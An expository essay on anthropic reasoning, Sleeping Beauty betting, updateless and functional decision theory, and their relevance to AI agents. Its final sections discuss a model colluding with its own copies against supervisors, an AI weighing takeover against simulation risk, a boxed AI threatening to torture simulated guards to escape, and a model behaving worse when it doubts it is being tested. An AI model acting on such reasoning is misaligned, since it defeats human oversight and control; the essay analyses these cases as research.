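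Let *p* be 0.5 and let the two populations be 1,000 and 100. A pound raises the average by 1/1,000 in the larger population and by 1/100 in the smaller. The X coupon pays only when the population is large, so it is worth 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005. The Y coupon pays half the time in either case, so it is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 0.00275,

which is five and a half times as much.

A believer in the Doomsday argument would make the same choice. If she is one of the first 100 humans, SSA shifts the odds on survival from 1:1 to 1:10, so she gives survival a probability of 1/11. The X coupon is then worth about 9p to her and the Y coupon 50p, again a ratio of exactly 5.5. But Armstrong's average utilitarian still gives humanity an even chance of survival. She prefers the Y coupon because a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it. A total utilitarian is indifferent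 between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom is a quirk of average utilitarianism.

This explains well why the two halves of the old dispute behave as they do, but it is a weaker reason to feel reassured about extinction. The original argument was that people should expect an early end. Armstrong answers it by using the ordinary probability *p* throughout, but a believer in SSA would say that her birth rank gives her reason to revise *p*.

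Armstrong also claims that ADT has an advantage over SIA in cases with infinitely many observers. SIA breaks down as soon as the *expected* number of observers is infinite, while ADT works unchanged if the agents' utilities are bounded or if they have finitely many options. Bounded utility is sufficient, but having finitely many options doesn't seem to be, because a total utilitarian with only two options may find that both have infinite expected value and be unable to compare them.

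### What Beauty should believe

Several readers felt that Armstrong had changed the subject. One pointed out that the puzzle is about a degree of belief, not a decision, and asked whether Armstrong was claiming to have solved it or just thought it stopped mattering once the decisions were settled. Armstrong said it was an error to talk about the "real" odds, because agents with different odds can make the same decision in every anthropic situation.

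Another reader made a related complaint about Psy-Kosh's problem, that a theory which simply recovers the updateless answer, "nay", does not explain what is wrong with the reasoning that leads to "yea". Armstrong suggested that standard decision theory may not deal properly with identical agents and common policies. This identifies the general area of the mistake but not the specific error.

Armstrong's position suited people who already doubted that "observer" was a well-defined category. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that the set of all observers can't be the set of all conscious beings, because consciousness is a label that brains attach to some physical processes and has no sharp boundary. In February 2015 he added an update adopting Armstrong's view. Researchers who estimate how common space-faring civilisations are have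 also used ADT, alongside SSA and SIA, to work out which estimates matter for decisions. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* treats all of these approaches as different ways of betting on possible worlds, a description that a charity or government can accept if it only needs the theory to help it choose where to spend its money.

Like UDT, ADT does not help answer Slepnev's question about what someone should expect to see when she goes through many copying experiments. She can work out what to pay for every coupon she is offered and still wonder, as the machine starts, what she is about to see. When a reader raised anticipation with Armstrong, he called it an interesting question and said he often wondered whether it was meaningful. The reader often wondered too, but did not think confusion about the question was enough reason to believe it meaningless.

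## Later work on pairing belief rules with decision rules, 2010–2026

Armstrong had argued that an agent's bets depend on both the probabilities she assigns and how far she thinks her choice determines what her copies do. From 2010, philosophers and computer scientists worked out which combinations of a belief rule and a decision rule serve an agent well. They also argued about whether the answer should affect what anyone believes.

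### Four prices for one coupon

Armstrong's coupon example shows how much the pairing of belief rule and decision rule matters. At each waking, Beauty can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She wants to make as much money as possible in total. Judged on Sunday, her best plan is to buy whenever *x* is below 2/3.

When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 if she uses SSA (with only her own wakings in the reference class) and 2/3 if she uses SIA. If the coin landed tails, she counts a gain of 1 − *x* from the coupon in front of her under CDT, or 2(1 − *x*) from both purchases under EDT. If it landed heads, she counts a loss of *x* under either theory.

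| Combination | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* | 4/5 |

Two of the four combinations, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, match the Sunday plan. A Beauty who instead uses CDT with SSA refuses the coupon at 60p, although a policy of buying at that price earns 10p per experiment on average. A Beauty who uses EDT with SIA buys it at 75p and loses 12.5p on average.

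Critics accuse EDT with SIA of counting copies twice. Because tails brings two wakings, SIA doubles the odds on tails and EDT doubles the money at stake. Either adjustment alone gives the right betting odds of 2 to 1, but together they give 4 to 1. The error grows with the number of wakings. If tails brought ten, the best price would be 10/11, or about 91p, but EDT with SIA would bet at 100 to 1 and pay up to 99p.

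Paul Christiano found the same effect with ordinary evidence. In his example, recounted in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50% and then consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time. It displays "true", and he thinks he should obviously bet at 99%. But suppose many copies of him across a large universe are doing the same with their own calculators, and he cares about their winnings as much as his own. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and bet on it, and if it is false, only 1% do. An agent using EDT who has already updated to odds of 99 to 1 multiplies them by 99 again to account for the number of copies who bet with him, which gives 9,801 to 1, or about 99.99%. Christiano concluded that someone who uses EDT should not update at all, and should account for the evidence only through the number of copies.

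*Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if SSA uses a wider reference class, no standard decision theory combines with it to give the best advance decisions. In Armstrong's example, if Beauty includes the eight bystanders in her reference class, though she cares nothing about their money, her odds on tails when she wakes are 9 to 5. She would then pay up to 9/14 (64p) under CDT and up to 18/23 (78p) under EDT, while the best limit is still 67p.

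### Bets that guarantee a loss

When a combination departs from the best plan, a bookmaker can sometimes make money from it with certainty. Armstrong's example of a halfer who loses £5 however the coin lands uses bets that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004. They work only against CDT with SSA. Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) has a set that works against EDT with SIA, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates it with a small adjustable margin. With the margin at $1, the bets are:

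| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Monday | −$19 | +$6 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +$6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so everyone favours it. At each waking, a Beauty who uses EDT with SIA values the second bet at ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67, and accepts it. The other three combinations give the second bet a negative value.

Briggs also proved that the two combinations with the right coupon price, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, are safe from any such scheme, and not only in the original problem. Conitzer explains why in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). Suppose a world has prior probability P and N wakings, and a bet earns X at each waking. A halfer using EDT gives the world probability P and counts a gain of N × X, while a thirder using CDT gives it a probability proportional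 to P × N and counts a gain of X. Both therefore accept exactly when the sum of P × N × X over all the worlds is positive. That sum is the bet's expected earnings, judged on Sunday, if the bettor takes it at every waking. Bets that each have positive expected earnings on Sunday can't add up to a loss in every world.

One condition of the result is that the bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does. Hitchcock showed why with a scheme against thirders. On Sunday the bookmaker charges $15 for a bet that pays $30 on heads, and on Monday he charges $20 for one that pays $30 on tails. A thirder buys both and loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday, because if he sold the second bet on Tuesday as well, she would make $5 on tails. And if she knows that he offers it only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she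 turns it down. For Hitchcock, a fair bookmaker has to take the same drug as Beauty and wake at the same times.

Conitzer found that Briggs had also assumed, without stating it, that every waking feels the same to Beauty. In his variant, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, but in rooms of different colours. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay $20 for a bet that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a bet that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

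| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Second bet, all wakings | −$24 | +$18 | +$18 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room, which rules out the last column. Each of the other three worlds contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. A causal theorist expects the second bet to pay ⅔ × $33 = $22, so she won't pay $24 for it. An evidential theorist reasons that the colour of the room doesn't affect the merits of the bet, so if she accepts here she also accepts in a black room. She expects a net gain of ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4 and buys the bet in either room. Before the experiment starts, the expected loss from always buying it is $3.

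She mistakenly counts only the black rooms where her bet wins. She leaves out the world in which she wakes in a black room and loses, because waking in a white room has ruled it out. Alice left out the same kind of case in Psy-Kosh's problem when she ignored the occasions on which other people were deciders and she wasn't.

An evidential theorist could avoid this result by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Conitzer found this hard to believe, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He added that one can stipulate a brain scan showing that the colour of the room does not influence Beauty's decisions. The result does not depend on amnesia either, since it also holds in his version with two like-minded Beauties who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms.

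Conitzer called this a serious blow to EDT, but it may count only against EDT combined with updating. Someone who chooses a policy in advance can treat her decisions in white and black rooms as perfectly correlated, see that buying the second bet loses $3 on average, and refuse it.

### Forgetful agents

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proved a more general result that covers whole policies, not just single bets. It applies to agents without memory, whose actions can depend only on what they currently observe. If a policy is best for such an agent by UDT's standard, the agent has no reason to depart from it when using CDT with SIA.

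The coupon shows why the two standards agree. Judged on Sunday, buying is worth 1 − 3*x*/2 per experiment. To a thirder using CDT, it is worth ⅔ − *x* per waking. There are 1.5 wakings per experiment on average, and 1.5 × (⅔ − *x*) is 1 − 3*x*/2. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the general form. Group together all the decision points that a player cannot tell apart, and consider making one action slightly more likely at all of them. The rate at which this raises her average payoff equals the value that CDT with SIA assigns to the action, multiplied by the number of times she can expect to face the decision. (Their name for the belief rule is "generalized thirding". It divides the chance of reaching each decision point by the expected number of visits to the whole group.)

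So no single change to a best policy looks attractive, but this can also be true of a worse policy. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem, leaving at the first intersection is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should drive past both. But if he plans to leave, then under CDT with SIA he is certain that he is at the first intersection and expects to leave at the second if he continues. He therefore sticks to his plan, which is worth 1.

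EDT does better here, because the driver considers changing what he does at both intersections together. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2022 that every policy that is best in advance is stable under EDT combined with a halfer's rule, and that every policy stable in that sense is also stable under CDT with the thirder's rule. The halfer's rule here rules out histories of the game that never reach the present decision, then weights the remaining complete histories by their prior probabilities. The two kinds of stability coincide if the player never meets the same decision twice in one run of the game.

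EDT can still leave a player with a poor policy when she makes different kinds of decision. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues use a game in which she earns 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R, then Y. She can't tell the L-or-R decisions apart, so her best policy is to toss a coin for each of them and then choose X, which earns 5/4 on average. If she instead plans on R and Y, she earns 1, and she can't improve on this without changing both kinds of decision. Dai had revised UDT in 2010 for much the same reason, making the agent compare whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

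Finding the best policy amounts to maximizing a polynomial, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Policies stable under CDT with SIA are easier to look for. They are the points where no small step raises the payoff, to a first-order approximation, so a computer can search for them by repeatedly taking small steps that raise it.

Games with imperfect recall and more than one player may have no stable combination of strategies. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again as she kicks. She can score only if the two picks match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive there. If she picks at random both times, half her shots fail because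 her picks don't match, so she would rather commit to one side. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that giving one player perfect recall can also hurt both players in a two-player game, reducing their payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of their former value.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, moved from proofs to experiments. They built 61 test problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny ones, so they searched for policies stable under CDT instead. They used a technique called regret matching, which favours each option according to how much the player would have gained by choosing it earlier. It was often orders of magnitude faster than the standard uphill search, and its policies were at least as good.

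In this research, the thirder's probabilities are a convenient way to compute a slope. A halfer can use the same algorithm without changing her mind about the coin, as long as she treats those probabilities only as part of the calculation.

### Whether bets should guide belief

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes a natural way to try to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is to turn it into a decision, work out what each belief prescribes, and ask whether the result seems reasonable when one steps back. Briggs's theorem limits what this approach can achieve. A halfer and a thirder with suitable decision theories pass the same tests, so the tests can't distinguish between their beliefs unless one chooses a decision theory first.

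In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) rejects the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He argues that she should bet so that her wealth grows as fast as possible over many repetitions, and he finds that a thirder who does this is safe from sure losses while a halfer is not. Suppose that at every waking she can stake part of her wealth on tails at even money. Her wealth grows fastest if she stakes one-third of it each time. The Kelly criterion, the standard formula for such bets, gives the same fraction if she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3, but gives a stake of zero if she thinks the probability is 1/2. However, a halfer who counts the growth from both tails wakings also arrives at one-third, so this example does not separate the effect of her belief from the effect of how she counts wakings.

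*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position. It accepts Briggs's point that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss only for a halfer who uses causal decision theory (CDT), and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended SIA mainly on grounds unrelated to betting. His essays on the subject became the first chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis, which a Future of Humanity Institute scholarship funded. In the last essay, *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that the Presumptuous Philosopher might be a "good bullet", a consequence that is unpleasant to accept but leaves one with a simple theory. He compared it to the repugnant conclusion in ethics, the claim that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. Some philosophers have spent decades inventing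 complicated theories to avoid that conclusion, and he thought SSA's reference classes and Adam's deer were signs of the same trouble.

He also thought that the reasoning behind the thirder's answer leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. She should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a probability of 1/4. If they then tell her that it is not the Tuesday after heads, she should give each of the remaining three a probability of 1/3. Anyone who accepts this argument lets the number of wakings in a world affect its probability, as the philosopher does on a larger scale.

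Carlsmith acknowledged that SIA has problems. It makes a person certain that there are infinitely many observers, which had troubled Bostrom, and gives her no clear way to compare infinite worlds. If heads creates infinitely many copies of her and tails does so twice, it is unclear whether she should favour tails. SIA could also lead her to believe anyone who claims that an absurdly large number of her copies are hidden in a closet. Carlsmith replied that expected utility theory and the total view in population ethics have similar problems with huge numbers, and people still use both.

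In Carlsmith's picture of SIA, possible people wait in a hat, and the number drawn out for each world is the number of people it contains. A critic may object that this is implicitly dualist, because it treats a person as something that could have existed apart from her particular body and brain. Carlsmith conceded that the picture was not clean, and wondered what the hat was supposed to be.

Carlsmith accepted that SIA leads to inconsistency over time with some decision theories, including the odds of 4 to 1 in the coupon case. He advised anyone troubled by this to use an updateless decision theory but keep epistemology. Carl Shulman compared this to calling oneself a Democrat while opposing every Democratic policy, since someone who believes SIA but acts updatelessly may behave like a halfer throughout. Carlsmith replied that selfish people and causal decision theorists can also ask whether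 the human race will end soon or whether the universe is infinite, and that an answer that assumes altruism and a particular decision theory doesn't help them. In a discussion of his essays, someone made a similar point using a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A person who wants to take only one box can do so without persuading herself that the boxes are opaque.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* addresses the hardest case for this view, in which Beauty loses $2 with certainty. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, the Sunday bet is already settled when she wakes, and by her own probabilities the second is worth taking. The essay holds that she makes no mistake in either case. This is consistent, but it means she would pay on Sunday to stop herself from doing what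 she will correctly judge to be best on Monday. People who pay Omega in counterfactual mugging think a decision theory should prevent this.

The essay's other argument is stronger. The proof that EDT works best with a halfer's beliefs assumes that the people who act as the agent does are exactly those in her state of knowledge, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own. If she chose her beliefs to suit her decision theory, her confidence that a coin had landed heads would have to change when she became more selfish, or when a philosopher raised her confidence in CDT. Nobody forms beliefs about anything else this way. The essay also asks whether someone who made only one decision in her life, and whom no bookmaker could exploit, would be free to believe whatever she liked. If not, some rules of belief are justified by something other than bets. Christiano himself accepted that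 considerations such as simplicity can help choose an agent's starting probabilities, and according to the essay there is no reason to use such standards there but ignore them when the agent updates.

### Functional decision theory

While these arguments went on, MIRI was trying to interest academic philosophers in a successor to TDT and UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares called functional decision theory (FDT). Like its predecessors, FDT has the agent compare the possible outputs of a computation that others may share. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this computation as a mathematical function.

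Levinstein and Soares explained the theory to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using an old story. Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or pay a small sum to flee to Aleppo, and he will wait in the city he predicted. A causal theorist who expects to stay concludes that Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once she expects to flee, the same reasoning favors staying. An agent using FDT takes Death's prediction to match its decision whatever it decides, so it stays and saves the money.

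A philosophy journal rejected the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares after Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it and recommended major revisions. Schwarz published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his first example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever learn what you did. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers would probably have left alone someone who refuses. Schwarz thought this was insane, since it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He admitted that neither side could prove its case from premises the other accepted.

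Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the claim that agents using FDT do better. Schwarz answered that this depends on the comparison. People already facing a blackmailer do better if they pay, though people known to refuse may do better overall because they face fewer blackmailers. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might care about the overall comparison, but its result depends on the environment, which could contain someone who punishes agents for using FDT. Schwarz would rather build a causal agent that cares about others and has some pride. It would cooperate with its twin and defy blackmailers because it wanted to, without needing a new decision theory.

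He also described a man deciding whether to have children. Having them will make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. So FDT recommends having them, and he has a worse life than a causal theorist would. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller pays for a rescue that has already taken place. A defender of FDT can therefore accept the recommendation, though the man loses much more than the traveller does.

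Schwarz's technical objection concerned the step for which Dai had used "mathematical intuition" as a placeholder in 2009. If the function outputs "one box", the supposition that it outputs "both" is mathematically false. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that the problem was open. Schwarz suggested that they could avoid it by having the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. He could not see why they had not done so.

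In 2019 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted another critique of FDT on LessWrong. In his best-known example, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and she has left a note saying she predicted you would take the right-hand box. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box, even though you would burn to death.

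Defenders replied that almost nobody who would take the left-hand box ever sees a bomb in it. Beforehand, such a person can expect to save $100 at a risk of death far smaller than that of crossing a road. This is a reason to have the disposition, but not to act on it after seeing the bomb. The same problem had arisen in the 2009 dispute about counterfactual mugging, where $100 was at stake instead of a life.

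Levinstein continued to publish on the subject in academic journals. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with David Lewis that EDT rewards people for avoiding bad news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because FDT and other theories without that fault also recommend taking one box. By 2024, a paper in a philosophy journal could use FDT as a standard theory for comparison, whether or not the referees accepted it.

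### The price of never updating

An updateless agent also depends heavily on the probabilities it starts with. Suppose its prior assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the existence of a being that pays $1 million to anyone who would give up $100 in a world where the being doesn't exist. The agent then finds convincing evidence that there is no such being. It still gives up the $100, because under its prior that policy is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 − 0.999 × $100, or about $900. If its designers should have set that probability at one in a billion, nothing the agent observes will correct the error.

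Ordinary learning, as in Dai's urn example, doesn't have this problem, which arises only when something in a world the agent has ruled out depends on what it does in this one. One remedy is to let the agent learn for a while before it fixes its policy, but someone then has to decide for how long. The same question comes up about arithmetic in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi.

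The main attraction of UDT is still that an agent using it should have little reason to rewrite itself. Because of Löb's theorem, MIRI had struggled to prove anything of this kind for agents that rely on logical proof. In 2013 Armstrong noticed that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation and sketches the first basic results on when an expected-utility maximiser keeps its properties over time. The results cover several versions of UDT.

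Dai had become less confident by then. In his 2023 essay he wrote that MIRI had perhaps made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had claimed only that this line of thought shows that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He now saw many open problems instead of one large one, the choice between CDT and EDT, and he was not sure that UDT was even on the right track.

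Several of the problems on his list go back to the exchanges of 2009 and 2010. A CDT program still does better than the TDT programs in a mixed pool, and he did not know what to conclude from this. Nobody had a satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. UDT treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, but he asked whether that was right and where the preferences come from. People seem to care about themselves in particular, while UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds and doesn't single out any person as "me". UDT also assumes an agent that can read its own source code, so it is unclear how people should work out whose decisions are linked with theirs.

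One researcher replied that most of the list reduces to two questions in infra-Bayesianism, a newer mathematical theory of learning agents, and sketched how such agents would bargain. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, identical agents would all cooperate, but agents with different priors might not. While writing out the details, the researcher found that some of the claims in the first reply were wrong. One version of the theory also implied that experiences worse than death do not matter, a consequence its own defender disliked. Dai said he would still consider most of the problems wide open. By then he had turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them.

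## Why the puzzles were thought to matter for AI agents

When Dai asked the Extropians in 1997 about a sleeper who may have been duplicated, he was wondering how people would handle probabilities once they could copy minds. He later said that AI had not interested him at all then. The Singularity Institute became interested in these puzzles because of AI, while the Future of Humanity Institute also wanted to estimate the risk of human extinction. The arguments that an artificial agent has to deal with something like Sleeping Beauty therefore came from people with different aims, and some are much better than others.

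### Agents that can be copied

The simplest argument is that software is easy to copy, while nobody has yet duplicated a person. The same program often runs on many machines at once, and if every copy gets the same input, none of them can tell which machine it is on.

*List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) includes Sleeping Beauty and self-locating uncertainty in general. It also includes Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, logical uncertainty, how to choose if all possible worlds exist, and how to design an agent that cares about the outside world, not just its own sensory inputs. Yudkowsky's colleague Marcello had argued that AIs should not use anthropic reasoning because they should not be conscious. But an unconscious program can also run in several places and still have to choose, like the oracle Dai imagined in 2001.

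A firm might run one copy of a program on quiet days and nine copies on busy days, with equal numbers of each kind of day. Every copy gets the same input and has to guess which kind of day it is. Over a hundred days there are 50 runs on quiet days and 450 on busy ones. If the firm scores every run separately, the program should answer as if it were 90% sure that the day is busy. If the firm takes one action a day based on the copies' shared answer, the program should treat the two kinds of day as equally likely. These are the same odds as in the charity game with one or nine deciders. Copying makes the puzzle a practical one for software, but also easier to solve, because an engineer can get these odds from a log and knows how the firm keeps score. She can then pick the policy with the best average result without deciding what the program ought to believe.

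A reader of Dai's list made a similar point about robot arms. Two arms wired to one controller move together, and so do two arms with separate controllers in identical states. A control engineer treats both arrangements alike. The reader thought philosophers found the second puzzling only because they had a poor concept of causality. Dai replied that his interest was mostly philosophical to begin with, and asked whether the reader also considered von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on decision theory irrelevant.

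The engineer's approach works for exact copies that she knows about. It helps less when an AI has to find its own copies or shares the world with programs that only resemble it. *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that a large enough environment may contain other copies of the agent. The agent then has no clear boundary where its outputs enter the world.

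*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between these two researchers and Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. Demski said that if an agent identifies with one physical instance of itself, it has to average over the places where that instance might be. If it instead chooses one act for all its instances, it doesn't need self-locating probabilities. It can also choose a policy that covers every input it might receive. In his experience, nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that an agent should consider itself in control of agents that sufficiently resemble it, but they still debated updatelessness.

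Beckstead asked how much resemblance is enough, and gave the example of how many votes in a presidential election one voter should regard as her own. Demski would base the number on how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, perhaps after setting aside some of what she knows. He added that this should rarely change what she does, because few voters reason this way. His answer is sensible, but it isn't a formula that anyone could program, and an AI that shares a model with another but has different instructions would need such a formula.

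Garrabrant also mentioned, half joking, that designers might prefer to build tools that do not identify with their algorithm. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work has a serious reason to want the checker to treat the other copy as a stranger, because a model that readily cooperates with its copies could also cooperate with them against its supervisors.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

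LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a different reason. A self-improving AI has to analyse its own behaviour and that of any successor it may build, so it needs a theory that treats the agent as part of the world. If it foresees that its decision rule will do badly, it has a motive to replace the rule. If designers knew which rule it would eventually settle on, they could perhaps use that rule from the start.

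A CDT agent that can rewrite itself seems to end up with an odd decision theory. Suppose it rewrites itself at noon and expects to face Newcomb's problem many times that afternoon. It makes itself take one box if the predictor examines it after noon, because the prediction will then be an effect of the rewriting. If the predictor examined it in the morning, it makes itself take both, because it sees no benefit in taking one box when the prediction is already fixed. LessWrong writers call the result "son of CDT". It never becomes TDT or UDT because it still takes both boxes in the morning cases.

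An AI would probably correct many of the faults in its decision rule by itself, which makes it less urgent for designers to do so. But it would judge the corrections by the rule it started with, so a flawed starting rule could have lasting effects. Agents also might not all end up with the same rule. Even a TDT agent would choose to enter a CDT program in the pool of TDT programs described earlier, because a program's success depends on which other programs it faces.

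By 2019, when he wrote *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai no longer expected human researchers to solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. He therefore thought any potentially superintelligent AI would have to be able to find and fix the flaws in its own decision theory. A reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to do this without being able to check that it had no flaws. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and that a definition could itself be flawed. He added that however long researchers searched, they could not be sure they had found every flaw.

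Dai thought it would be easier to study how people solve philosophical problems in general than to solve each problem separately, just as someone who has to factor a large number does better to look for an algorithm than to try possible factors by hand. He also guessed that people may already be close enough to the right way of doing philosophy to correct their remaining mistakes, whereas their decision theory is clearly too far off. Another reader objected that this was circular, because we would need a safe AI to solve a problem that we have to solve to make AI safe. Dai wished the world would agree not to build such AI until researchers had studied every aspect of its safety, but since that seemed unlikely, he saw no way to avoid leaving some of the work to the AI.

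### Agents that may be in a simulation

In his simulation argument, Bostrom reasoned that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of minds like ours, most such minds are simulated, and anyone who can't tell whether she is simulated should suspect that she is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied this to AI and called the result "anthropic capture". A mature civilisation could simulate a new superintelligence that uses the resources of only one planet many times, using little of its own resources, so the superintelligence might reasonably think that it is in a simulation. If it expects the simulators to reward AIs that cooperate with their makers, it may cooperate even when it could take over the real world.

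Suppose an AI will get 95% of what it wants if it cooperates, whether or not it is in a simulation. If it rebels, it will get everything in the real world but nothing in a simulation. It does better to cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is in a simulation. The argument only works for an AI whose goals are fairly easy to satisfy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value control of the galaxy a trillion times more than any reward the simulators could offer, in which case it would rebel even if it thought it had only a tiny chance of being in the real world.

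The AI also has to guess what the simulators want, and they may not care whether it obeys its makers. Paul Christiano described a worrying version of this in 2016. An AI that weights hypotheses by program length, as in Dai's old proposal, might give a lot of weight to worlds in which some other intelligence runs simulations to influence it. It would then serve that intelligence instead of the people who built it.

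An updateless AI doesn't need to assign a probability to being in a simulation. If it cares only about the real world, what happens inside a simulation matters to it only if the simulators' response affects the real world. Anthropic capture therefore depends on the AI's preferences as well as its beliefs.

Armstrong reversed the idea in a LessWrong post of February 2010. An AI locked in a computer tells its guard that it will create millions of conscious copies of him in exactly his situation and torture every copy that refuses to let it out. It then asks how sure he is that he is the original. Under SIA, if he believes the AI will carry out its threat, he should be almost certain that he is a copy. If he follows the policy he would have chosen in advance, he refuses, because an AI that can predict his refusal gains nothing by making the threat.

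Something a little like anthropic capture now happens when researchers test language models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This suggests that a model's belief about its situation can restrain it, and that it might behave worse when it correctly concludes that nobody is testing it.

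### Estimating risk from a planet that survived

Apart from agent design, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also used anthropic reasoning to study how likely various disasters are, since much of the evidence comes from a planet where people happen to have survived.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes partly from how often they have happened. But the record on our planet can't include an event that would have prevented us from existing. In the paper's simplest model, a past catastrophe had probability *P* of happening and, if it happened, probability *Q* of preventing observers. Among the worlds that do have observers, the proportion that had the catastrophe is

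*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.9, this comes to 1/11. Observers who estimated the risk from how often such worlds show a catastrophe would get about 9% when the true risk was 50%, and they would underestimate it by more if the event were deadlier.

The main objection is that the observers have another piece of evidence, which is that they exist. Suppose they are unsure whether *P* is 0.5 or 0.1, and they find no trace of a catastrophe:

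| | If *P* is 0.5 | If *P* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that observers exist | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Chance of a clean record, given that they exist | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Chance of both | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If they use only the middle row, their clean record gives them almost no evidence either way. If they also count their existence as evidence, the combined evidence favours the safer hypothesis by 9 to 5, exactly as it would if there were no selection effect. Under SIA they do count it, so the shadow disappears. Under SSA, whether they should count it depends on the size of the universe. If there are enough planets, there will be observers somewhere on either hypothesis, and only the middle row matters. How reassuring Earth's quiet past should be therefore depends partly on whether halfers or thirders are right.

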